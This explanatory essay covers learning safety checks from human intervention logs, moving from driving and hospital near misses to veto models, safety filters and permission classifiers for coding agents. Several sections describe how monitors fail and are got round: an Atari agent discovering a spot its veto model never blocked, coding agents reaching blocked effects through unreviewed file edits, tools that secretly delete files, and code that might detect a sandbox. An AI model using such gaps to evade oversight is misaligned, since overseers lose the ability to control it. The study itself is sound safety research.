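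Engineers who test automatic emergency brakes, which the European Union has required on new cars since July 2024, have the same problem. When the brakes come on and no crash follows, it is unclear whether the braking was necessary. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, try to answer this by reconstructing the missing outcome. They keep the other road user's recorded movements and the car's actual path, but hold the car's acceleration at the value it had when the brake system predicted a collision, as if the driver had noticed nothing. If the two collide in this reconstruction, the prediction was right and the braking was justified.

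The reconstruction assumes that the other road user would have moved the same way whatever the car did, and that the driver would not have steered around the danger. Betschinske and Peters defend both assumptions by pointing out that the brake system looks at most five seconds ahead. That defence is fair for a car following a lorry, but less convincing for a pedestrian who sees a vehicle coming and can jump out of the way.

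They also designed their method to count doubtful activations as false alarms, because they want to catch every case of a car braking for no reason. The method may therefore mislabel a justified activation, but it is meant never to count a false alarm as justified. If a developer used the same rule to clean a log of human interventions, some real dangers would lose their labels, and the veto model would learn that they were safe.

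### What counts as a near miss

Whether an intervention was needed also depends on what "needed" means. Betschinske and Peters find three definitions in the literature on emergency braking. An intervention may be needed when the user expects one, when some measurement of the situation passes a danger level, or when a collision would otherwise have been inevitable. For example, a car under software control might pass five centimetres behind a pedestrian crossing the road while the driver is looking at the radio and sees none of it.

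Judged by user expectation, the car needed no intervention, because the driver noticed nothing unexpected. If the driver watched a video of the moment that evening, they would probably say it had needed one. The judgment therefore depends on whether "expectation" means what the driver thought at the time or what they would have thought with a clear view, and the log records only the first.

If we judge only by outcome, a car that narrowly misses a pedestrian without anyone intervening needed no intervention. By that standard, there are no unlabelled near misses, because any event that ended well without help counts as fine. The software gets credit even if the car missed the pedestrian only because of how fast they were walking.

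The answer depends on which quantity we measure. Time to collision, one of Wang and Zhou's indicators, is defined only if the two road users will collide by carrying on as before. Here they will miss each other by five centimetres, so it is undefined. The simplified brake system that Betschinske and Peters built for their tests likewise predicts a collision only when the expected distance falls to zero. Another common measure, *post-encroachment time*, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres a second, covering five centimetres takes about a thirtieth of a second, which is alarmingly short.

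A useful definition of a near miss has to account for what could easily have happened. In patient safety, researchers define a near miss as an unplanned event that could have harmed a patient but did not, either by chance or because somebody caught it. A near miss gets a label when a supervisor catches the danger, but usually not when luck prevents the harm.

One way to make "could have" more precise is to imagine replaying the moment many times with ordinary variations, such as a slightly slower pedestrian or a slightly faster car. The event was dangerous if a substantial share of the replays end in serious harm, and a dangerous event that ended without harm was a near miss. The pedestrian in the example easily qualifies, because a delay of a twentieth of a second would have put them in front of the car. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to this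 for traffic research, which is to add crash-free cases to the training data when a model estimates that the probability of a crash was above a set level. People still have to choose that level and decide which variations are ordinary.

### Near misses that people notice

Some near misses are seen but never recorded. The best numbers come from hospitals, which have asked staff to report near misses for decades. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, surveyed operating-room nurses at a large hospital in Nanchong, China. Of the 2,200 nurses whose answers they analysed, 1,551 (70.5%) had seen at least one near miss in the previous twelve months. Of those, only 478 (30.8%) had formally reported one.

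These figures count nurses, so they do not show what share of near misses went unreported. A nurse who saw ten and reported one counts as a reporter, and two nurses may have seen the same event. The answers also rely on memory and come from one hospital. The survey could not count near misses that no nurse noticed, and the 649 nurses who saw none may have had a safe year or may have failed to notice some.

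Nurses who rated the reporting system one standard deviation above average for ease and usefulness had about 2.2 times the odds of having filed a report. Those who felt more deterred by concerns such as blame, lack of time or damaged working relationships had lower odds. Because each nurse answered only once, the survey cannot show whether a good system encourages reporting or whether reporting improves nurses' opinion of the system.

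Filing a report takes time after the event, whereas pressing a stop button takes a second, so the 31% is not an estimate of how often supervisors intervene. It is more relevant to logs that depend on somebody adding a note afterwards, such as those made with the "Critical" button, which Uber's test drivers had ten seconds to press. The most common near miss that the nurses saw was a wrong count of instruments, sponges or needles (47.3%). Operating teams count these items routinely, so an existing check will reveal this kind of near miss.

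Even real accidents go missing. Li, Cao and colleagues put the share of minor or non-injury crashes absent from police reports at 30–40%.

### Measuring how close it came

Engineers can find near misses without a human witness by computing a *surrogate measure*, a number that stands in for danger, over the whole log. They then relabel the moments without an intervention where the measure crosses a threshold. In driving, the usual measure is time to collision. If a car travels at 12 metres a second, 20 metres behind a cyclist riding at 4 metres a second, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds.

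| Moment | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 m | 8 m/s | 2.5 s |
| 0.9 seconds later | 12.8 m | 8 m/s | 1.6 s |
| 1.5 seconds later | 8 m | 8 m/s | 1.0 s |

At this point the software finally brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 4 metres to match the cyclist's speed and ends up 4 metres behind. The driver was looking elsewhere and never touched the pedals, so under the usual rule the whole episode counts as safe driving. Betschinske and Peters' simplified brake starts to slow the car below 1.6 seconds and brakes fully below 0.6. If a developer relabelled episodes using 1.6 seconds as the threshold, this one would become a near miss, and the approach speed in the seconds before it would be labelled dangerous.

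The difficulty is choosing the threshold. Li, Cao and colleagues object that researchers have not agreed on which values signal danger, except for very low ones, and that countless events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. They trust such measures to rank events from mild to severe, but not to estimate how likely a crash was. Betschinske and Peters' results vary greatly with the type of road. They ran their simulated brake on drone recordings of real traffic. After they excluded incomplete recordings, the brake activated 169 times in 602 km of driving through intersections, or once every 3.6 km. It never activated in nearly 36,000 km of motorway driving. Some of the activations at intersections must reflect the simulated system's crude predictions of movement, but people also routinely pass close to one another there. A threshold loose enough to find near misses on a motorway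 would record many false ones at intersections.

Time to collision also misses some obvious dangers. If a car follows 5 metres behind a lorry and both travel at 20 metres a second, their closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite. But the driver would have a quarter of a second to respond if the lorry stopped dead.

### Training on near misses

Once found, near misses seem to be valuable training data. The strongest claim comes from a University of Michigan-led study published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* describes a seesaw problem, in which developers train the driving software on simulated variations of one weakness and then a different weakness appears. Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test track, says that training on crashes and near misses together works better than training on crashes alone.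 In simulated tests, near misses occur about a thousand times as often as crashes. When the team tried its approach at Mcity, the vehicle's "safety performance" improved by 90%.

Neither the engineering school's account nor *Self-driving cars*, a summary from UMTRI, the university's transportation research institute, gives a unit for the 90% or says what the improved software was compared with. The figure could be a fall in crashes per mile or in the share of test scenarios that ended badly, and those could mean quite different things on a public road. The study's title is probably "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning", judging by a code archive that the Michigan group posted two years earlier, *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"* (2024). Dense learning, as the group used it in earlier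 work, removes the uneventful states from the training record and joins the critical ones together, so that the network trains on those.

The team generated its near misses in simulation. A simulator holds the exact position of every vehicle, so it can identify every near miss of the kinds its designers have defined without a supervisor. The result is good evidence that near misses help once a developer has them, but it is little evidence of how to find them in a log of human interventions.

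Liu describes a near miss as a dangerous situation that the vehicle got through without a crash, which makes it partly a success. This description also points to a labelling problem, because a single label for the whole episode, whether "safe" or "dangerous", gets part of it wrong. In the cyclist example, the hard braking at the end is worth copying, but the speed in the two seconds before it is not.

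Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* why a narrow escape can teach driving software more than a crash. In simulation, they trained the surrounding cars to harass the self-driving one, rewarding them for coming close and blocking its view, and penalizing them for hitting it hard. Four cars closing in from four sides would leave no way out, so the software would learn nothing from the crash. They alternated between training the attackers and training the driving software, so that the difficulty rose with the software's skill. They tested this only on a straight stretch of motorway with a few attacking cars, so the study illustrates the idea more than it proves it.

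Surrogate measures work only for dangers that somebody has already thought to measure. Time to collision requires a tracked object, so when the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, as they did in 97 of Wang and Zhou's safety-critical takeovers, the measure misses it too. It also doesn't detect wheels slipping on wet metal. A developer could add a check for wheel slip, but only after learning that slipping is a problem. Coding agents have no standard measure of how close a command came to disaster. Someone might count the files outside the project that each command could delete, but that would miss a command that sends customers' data to the wrong address. Surrogates can recover many near misses of known types that the supervisor overlooked, but a hazard that nobody has imagined stays in the log as safe.

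### Reviewing the log with hindsight

Reviewers can recognize dangers that no formula covers, and they know the outcome. Mistakes by coding agents show why knowing the outcome helps. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Half of the attempts had gone decisively wrong by step 7. They became impossible to rescue at around step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came at around step 16. A supervisor who reacted to that sign would object about nine steps after the mistake, and the usual rule would count all of those steps as good.

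The simplest way to use hindsight is to move the start of each intervention earlier. Schwager and colleagues do this for drivers who press a pedal to correct the car's speed. They extend the recorded correction back along the road by half its length, up to three seconds of driving. In a driving simulator, 43 people were more satisfied with software that adjusted itself in this way, and they intervened less often. This method accounts for slow reactions, but it needs an intervention to extend, so it can't label a near miss that nobody reacted to.

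Zhao and colleagues went further by showing the AI model that did the labelling each proposed action, what came before it and what happened next. The model then judged whether stepping in would have made the agent more likely to finish its task. People checked each proposed intervention against the full record, cross-checked the doubtful ones, and removed 570 of the 2,252 proposals. Most of the rejected labels concerned harmless imperfections, problems the agent had already noticed and was fixing, or requests for human help before the agent needed any.

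The audit's 570 removals are evidence about needless interventions but not about near misses, because nobody checked the allowed actions for dangers that the labelling model had passed. Zhao and colleagues also looked for errors mainly at decisive moments in failed runs, whereas near misses tend to be in runs that succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues also judged the need for help by task completion, so an agent that nearly overwrites a user's only copy of a database but finishes its task may well count as having needed none. They acknowledge that each record contains only the continuation that happened, so their labels are informed judgements, not measurements, of what an intervention would have changed.

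To find near misses, hindsight reviewers would need to sample the uneventful, successful parts of a log and ask what nearly went wrong. This is slow, and they can only judge what the cameras or the command history recorded. A metal cover that looks dry on video will seem harmless unless the robot slips.

### Leaving silence unlabelled

Developers can also stop treating a lack of intervention as a "safe" label. An easy first step is to discard the time when nobody was watching, if the company recorded the supervisor's attention. Among the 98 unlabelled encounters in the delivery robot's log, this would remove about 51 false "safe" labels, most of them at glass doors at night.

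For the time when somebody was watching, statisticians have a method called *positive-unlabelled learning*. The same situation arises in medicine. Hospital records show who has a diagnosis of diabetes, but the people without a diagnosis include many who have the disease and don't know it. The method takes the diagnosed cases as definite positives and treats everyone else as a mixture. Applied to interventions, it starts from this relation:

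P(labelled | x) = P(dangerous | x) × c

Here x is the state and the proposed action, and c is the chance that a dangerous case receives a label. An ordinary classifier trained on the log estimates the left-hand side. Dividing its output by c gives the probability of danger. The developer estimates c by averaging the classifier's output over labelled examples kept out of training, assuming that all of these examples were clearly dangerous.

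The key assumption is that c is the same for every dangerous case, so that the labelled dangers are a random sample of all dangers. In an intervention log, c is w × r, which varies widely between hazards. Kerbs supply 97% of the delivery robot's labels, so they dominate the average and c comes out at 0.83. The table shows the danger score each method would give, assuming the network can tell the hazards apart. The correct score is 100% in every row, because in each of these encounters the robot was about to do the wrong thing.

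| Hazard | Silence counted as safe | Unwatched time discarded | Positive-unlabelled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb drop | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Child stepping out between cars | 27% | 30% | 32% |
| Slippery metal cover | 4.5% | 5% | 5.4% |
| Glass door at night | 8% | 80% | 9.6% |

Discarding unwatched time fixes the problem with the glass doors, which arose because nobody was watching. The positive-unlabelled correction helps most with kerbs, which the veto model would have blocked anyway, and makes little difference for hazards that people fail to notice.

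The method also assumes that every labelled case is dangerous, but many are not. Nobody was in danger in at least 12 of the 30 takeovers in the Munich van's log. According to research that Schwager and colleagues cite, ordinary drivers mostly take over to adjust the car's speed to their liking when no traffic is involved. The correction would therefore raise the danger scores of harmless situations as well as dangerous ones.

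More elaborate versions let c vary by type of case, but then the developer needs a separate value for metal covers. The log has only about two labelled examples of them, which is too few to estimate it.

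## Learned veto models and hazards they were never shown

Correcting labels helps only with situations already in the log. It doesn't help with a level crossing the delivery robot has not yet encountered, and by the time the robot reaches one, a veto model may have replaced the people watching. Something very similar happened in an early attempt to replace a supervisor with a learned model.

### Three Atari games

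An Atari agent's death does no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose what would count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the barriers that protect the agent. In Road Runner, where the agent plays a bird chased by a coyote, it was losing a life on the first level. The agent can avoid each of these at the last moment by changing its action, so the person watching needed no skill at the game and only had to notice that a catastrophe was imminent.

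A new agent started playing at a reduced speed that a person could follow. For 4.5 hours, Saunders or his co-author Girish Sastry watched every frame and blocked the catastrophic actions. They then paused the game and trained the veto model on those decisions. They considered a miss far worse than a false alarm, so they chose a blocking threshold meant to leave no misses. The game then returned to full speed, and the veto model took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

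Agents trained without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the veto model, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with heavy penalties for catastrophes but no blocking, and those agents kept causing them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. The veto model therefore has to stay on permanently, and the agent will always be able to cause any catastrophe the model fails to block.

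Road Runner exposed such a gap. If the bird dies at the right moment, it replays part of the first level, where an agent can earn more points than on the second. The veto model blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames the agent found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues had trained the model on 20,000 labelled frames, about one for every 800 the agent had played by then.

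The corner looks different from the rest of the screen, and Saunders and colleagues presumed that this caused the network's mistake. But they also found wrong labels when they went back through the 20,000 frames. After they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the model, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 with no oversight. Bad labels and an unfamiliar position may both have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects. They may well have worked together, because correct labels outweigh a few wrong ones where the log has thousands of similar frames, but one wrong label could determine the network's prediction in a part of the screen with only a handful of frames.

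Training pushes an agent towards whatever earns points, so if a forbidden act earns them, the agent in effect searches for versions of it that the veto model fails to recognize. A gap that covers a tiny share of states at the start of training can become where the agent spends its time. A delivery robot could learn to drive along tram tracks that its veto model does not flag as a hazard, if its developers rewarded speed and the tracks were the quickest route.

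Pong provides evidence on the other side. Saunders and colleagues took the Pong veto model, which had learned from one agent's mistakes, and used it to guard several others, including one trained on an altered game that gave it points for entering the forbidden zone. The veto model blocked every attempt by every agent. This shows that a veto model can block agents it has never guarded, even one rewarded for causing the catastrophe. I think it worked because the hazard has only one form. Any agent that enters the zone has to lower its paddle through the same few positions, and a beginner had already done that 120 times under supervision. In Road Runner, by contrast, the coyote can catch the bird in many places.

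### When to send the supervisor home

In the Atari experiment, the held-out frames used to decide when the person could leave came from the same hours of supervision as the training frames. The corner trick appeared long after that supervision ended, so no held-out frame could have contained it.

The error can be large. Suppose the delivery robot's veto model catches 99% of dangerous approaches to kerbs and no other hazards. The developer tests it on held-out interventions, which contain hazards in the same proportions as the rest of the log.

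| | Interventions in the log | Dangerous encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb drops | 171 | 200 |
| All other hazards | 5 | 74 |
| Total | 176 | 274 |
| Caught by the kerb-only model | 169 (96%) | 198 (72%) |

The developer sees 96% and the robot gets 72%. A larger test set would only make the 96% more precise.

The test can also favour the worse of two models. A second veto model that recognized all four hazards and blocked all 274 dangerous actions would catch all 176 logged interventions, four percentage points more than the kerb-only model. But the log records the other 98 encounters as safe driving, so the test would count them as false alarms. The kerb-only model has only 29 false alarms, all at kerbs where nobody intervened. A developer trying to limit needless stops could easily pick the kerb-only model.

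### What more supervision would cost

An obvious remedy is to keep the person watching for longer. Saunders and colleagues worked out the price with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × K

The total time a person spends watching is C = t × ρ × K, where t is the time they need for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and K is the number of labelled catastrophes the veto model needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and K was 120, so C was just under four and a half hours.

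ρ was that low only because the agent was a beginner and kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If training had started with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game, collecting the same 120 labels would have taken 110 days of unbroken watching to teach a single rule about where a paddle may go. Working faster would not shorten this much, since people need at least a tenth of a second per observation.

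As an agent becomes safer, its supervisor has less to label, so most of the labels record mistakes from early in training. The veto model, however, is mostly used on a skilled agent, whose rare mistakes may look quite different.

Hazards that the agent reaches late take even more human time to cover. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and the algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching that many frames would take a year or more.

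The formula treats all catastrophes as one kind, but each kind has its own ρ. The hazard that produces labels most slowly determines how much human time is needed. In the delivery robot's log, that hazard is the child stepping out between cars. Saunders and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, agents that seek out catastrophes early on, which would lower ρ.

### An experiment that isolates the sampling

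In Road Runner, bad labels and unfamiliar positions were mixed together. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) separates them by simulating a supervisor who never looks away and never reacts late. In the labelling formula, w and r are both 1, so any hazard missing from the data is missing because of the states in which the feedback was given.

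The agents trained on a simplified version of a game and then moved to a version with a danger they could not perceive. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the altered game, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly underneath it, but it can't tell good fruit from bad. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes. In the altered game, some of the pipes are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them, but it can't tell copper from steel. A *blind spot* is a state in which the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it.

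The researchers trained a classifier to predict which states were blind spots, using labels gathered in several ways. In one, they picked states at random and had the supervisor judge what the agent would do there. In another, the agent played while the supervisor interrupted any unacceptable action, and not interrupting counted as approval, which is how an intervention log is made. In a third, the supervisor played the game, then judged the agent's choice wherever it would have differed from the supervisor's own.

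They also varied how demanding the supervisor was. A strict supervisor accepted only the best action, while a lenient one, in Catcher, objected only to the worst 5% or so of possible mistakes. The table gives the classifier's F1 score in Catcher on states that were not in its training data. F1 combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

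| Where the labels came from | Strict supervisor | Lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Corrections while the agent played | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Supervisor's own play, then review | 0.453 | 0.152 |

With the strict supervisor, random sampling gives a nearly perfect classifier, while corrections give a poor one. The supervisor redirects the agent as soon as it leaves the ideal course, so the agent never gets near the bad fruit, and the corrected runs look much like the supervisor's own play.

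A lenient supervisor interrupts only when the agent is almost under the bad fruit, so the labels come from closer to the danger and corrections do better. Random sampling does worse, because a more tolerant supervisor leaves fewer blind spots to learn from. The two columns define a blind spot differently, so comparing the corrections scores of 0.461 and 0.520 directly is risky. The gap between corrections and random sampling is a fairer measure, and it shrinks from 0.53 to 0.18. Demonstrations fall to 0.152, because a good player never goes near bad fruit and the review then marks most of the remaining disagreements as harmless.

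A supervisor who steps in earlier keeps the agent safer but records a narrower range of dangerous states.

With the strict supervisor, the classifier trained on corrections scored only 0.478 even on states that appeared in its feedback, against 0.996 for random sampling. Several real situations look identical to the agent, so a single state can have contradictory labels, and the method has to estimate how unreliable the labels are. Its estimates are good when the feedback is spread evenly across states but poor when it is concentrated on some of them.

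For FlappyBird, Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored an agent that used the classifier to decide when to ask the supervisor for the right move. With the strict supervisor, an agent that never asked scored −319 and one that always asked scored 13. With a classifier trained on corrections, the agent asked 21% of the time and scored −147, recovering about half of the loss. With the lenient supervisor, the classifier trained on reviewed demonstrations did worse than never asking (−373 against −316), because it judged the opening stretch of each flight safe and let the agent fly high into danger. Interventions were therefore useful in both games, and much more useful than watching an expert when the supervisor was lenient.

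The experiments used two small games and a simulated supervisor, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would give feedback at random states in practice. A company can't, for example, place a robot in randomly chosen situations in a city. The 0.994 shows how well the classifier could learn from an unbiased sample of states.

### Filters trained on behaviour that is too safe

Robotics engineers use *safety filters*, which are similar to veto models. A safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces dangerous ones with either a similar safe action or a cautious fallback. It usually relies on a *critic*, a network that estimates how close to failure the robot will come if it takes a given action in a given state and then does everything it can to stay safe.

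The critic often trains inside a learned simulator, usually on the actions of a policy whose only goal is to avoid failure. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that such a policy, faced with an open bag of sweets, may never grasp it. The critic then learns how safe it is to leave the bag alone but almost nothing about lifting or dragging it, which are the actions it has to judge once the robot is at work.

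In a test on a real robot arm holding a bag of Skittles, a fixed diagonal lift spilled the sweets every time when no filter was running. A filter whose critic was trained only on runs of the cautious policy made the arm move erratically, and the arm still spilled sweets in 20% of trials. When half of the training runs came instead from a policy aimed at doing the task, the arm spilled less often and slid the bag along the table, which kept the useful part of the movement.

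This repair works because the developer knows which policy the filter will guard and can train with it. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the task policy is given and does not change while the critic learns. If a company retrains its robots every month, the critic may have to judge actions that differ from those it was trained on.

Critics that learn from a fixed log have a related but worse fault. Training estimates how dangerous a state is by finding the least dangerous action available there and assuming the agent will take it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the critic underestimates the hazard if this search includes actions that are not in the log.

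As an invented example, suppose that a positive hazard value means harm is coming, and that all ten actions available in some state have a true value of 5. None of the ten is in the log, so the critic's estimates are off by a random amount of up to 8 in either direction. Each estimate has about a 19% chance of falling below zero. The procedure picks the lowest of the ten, so it has about an 87% chance of wrongly concluding that the state is safe. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but picking the lowest favors errors that make the state look safe. The Road Runner agent did much the same thing when it found its corner.

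Keswani and colleagues restrict the search to actions that appear in the log. They also train two critics and use the more pessimistic estimate. The resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on every task they tested from a standard set of simulated control tasks, but the method requires the policy to stay close to recorded behavior. Their data also include runs that ended in violations. A log of interventions has far fewer of those, because people step in to stop a run before harm occurs.

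### Models that already know about danger

All of these models learned about danger from a limited set of examples. A large language model is trained on much more, including accident reports and security manuals, so it doesn't need to see an intervention at a level crossing to treat the crossing as dangerous. Developers can also write hazards down as rules. If this works, the gaps in an intervention log matter much less. Coding agents are the best place to check whether it does.

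Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, as the company described it in March 2026, runs on one of the company's general-purpose models. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands and applies more than twenty written rules against actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, disabling logs or sending internal data outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterpart for OpenAI's Codex agent, in which a separate agent running on GPT-5.4 approves or denies any action that would reach outside a restricted working area. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), by an outside team, stress-tests Anthropic's classifier. The results depend heavily on where the dangerous actions came from.

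| Test | Source of the dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Agents' responses to 128 deliberately vague requests | 81% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Generated cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 9.7% |
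| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Generated attacks that plant instructions for the agent | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | One clearly dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Generated attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |

The top three rows concern the same product within a few weeks. Only the top row consists of real incidents, and it is skewed toward dangers that somebody noticed, although it includes cases flagged afterwards as well as those people caught live. Anthropic explains that the set is small because each case required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it. With nine misses out of 52, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

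Those misses support the case for pretrained models. In most of the ones Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, without having learned it from interventions. Its mistake was in judging whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not obviously agreed to have its history overwritten.

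OpenAI's team tests on invented cases because its internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues write, "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios". In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewing agent and it refused seven, so drawing a test set from that traffic would take an enormous amount of it. Invented cases solve the shortage, but the score then depends on what people chose to invent. The 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack. When the team added others, including destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although the team's researchers often agreed that the extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

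Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote difficult requests, in which the goal was clear but the target or the scale of the operation was not. As they acknowledge, their 81% therefore doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. Part of the result also reflects the product's design more than the classifier's judgement. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits inside the project, which Anthropic allows without consulting the classifier because users can review them later. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often used such edits to achieve the same effect. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

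The best evidence for pretrained models comes from a test in which Anthropic gave its classifier the same 1,053 planted commands that hired testers had mostly approved. The classifier blocked 937, including 800 that the testers had approved, and let through only six that they had caught. The classifier's performance, unlike the testers', didn't decline as sessions grew longer. But Anthropic's researchers already considered every planted command clearly dangerous, so the test measures attention to known hazards.

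Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to build attacks and keep some of them secret. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier using the shared attacks, the classifier caught about half of the secret ones it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it used to catch. The improvement therefore carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen, though these came from the same team as the shared ones. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic.

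A comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 points the same way. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. Both groups came from sessions that Anthropic's own safety pipeline had already flagged, so both figures leave out any harm the pipeline doesn't detect.

People also tend to write rules about dangers that somebody has already noticed or thought up. Anthropic took its published examples of what the classifier should block from its internal incident log, and it tuned the classifier towards overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of those. After the work with Apollo, it added further checks, such as whether the destination of an upload is public. Rules still cover considerably more than the incidents in the log, since one sentence about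 leaking data applies to many ways of doing it.

The results for agents that operate a computer through its screen are weaker. *OSGuard* (2026) tests how well pretrained models classify such an agent's actions, which are drawn from several sources. The most balanced model scored 0.85 on allowed actions, 0.80 on unrelated ones and 0.76 on unsafe ones. On runs whose tasks the designers had modified to contain risks, no model averaged more than 0.48.

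A pretrained model can't recognize some hazards, however much it knows, because its input doesn't contain the evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command `make clean`, which runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile contains. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its entire history, but a classifier that reads only the command receives the same text both times.

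The test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An agent caused harm in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no approval step, and in 62.7% with Claude Code's approval system, which ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own. On 682 other tasks, where the danger was less deliberately hidden, the approval system reduced harm from 19.7% to 14.8%.

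Making the classifier stricter didn't help much. When Wu and colleagues gave a strong model the full conversation, harm in the hidden-tool tasks fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Prompting it to predict what the command would do reduced harm to 3.9%, and it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The model could predict possible harm but had no way to detect whether the hazard was present.

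Wu and colleagues' system first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records which files changed and what tried to reach the network, and gives the model a short report before any change becomes permanent. With the report, the harm rate was 7.8% and false blocks fell to 1.0%. Inside Claude Code, with the agent and the approving model unchanged, the same procedure cut harm in the hidden-tool tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. The tasks suit the method because they were designed around harms that show up as changes to files. Wu and colleagues did not test code that detects the sealed copy and does damage only outside it, or code that waits a week before doing damage.

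## Policies trained to avoid or imitate interventions

A veto model blocks some of an agent's actions but doesn't otherwise change its behaviour. Retraining the agent on the same log changes which states it visits, and therefore which dangers it encounters and which ones the next log can contain. Agents trained to avoid interventions and agents trained to imitate corrections also learn different things about a dangerous state that nobody corrected.

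### A penalty for each intervention

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after every step, and training makes an action more likely if it tends to lead to a higher total. It is hard to write a reward for a job such as unfolding a cloth, so Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, took the reward from the interventions themselves. The step just before a person steps in gets −1, and every other step gets 0. The policy learns to maximize

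r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, an intervention 50 steps ahead costs the current action about 0.6, and one 300 steps ahead costs it 0.05. The penalty therefore reaches back to the choices that led into trouble, and fades with distance.

Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while one trained to avoid interventions learns to stay out of that situation. The supervisor doesn't need to be good at the task. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, a supervisor with about 15% of a reference expert's skill trained an intervention-avoiding policy that scored 108, compared with 100 for the expert and 25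 for a policy that copied the supervisor's corrections. With a person supervising, the method trained a real robot arm in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time, and after seven rounds the arm unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts.

These results depend on when the supervisor steps in. Luo and colleagues simulated a supervisor who usually intervened when the agent's action was clearly worse than the supervisor's own, and another who intervened at random. The table gives scores on the same scale, averaged over supervisors of three skill levels.

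| Simulated task | Avoidance, supervisor reacts to bad actions | Avoidance, supervisor steps in at random | Copying the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| Hopping on one leg | 109 | 91 | 49 |

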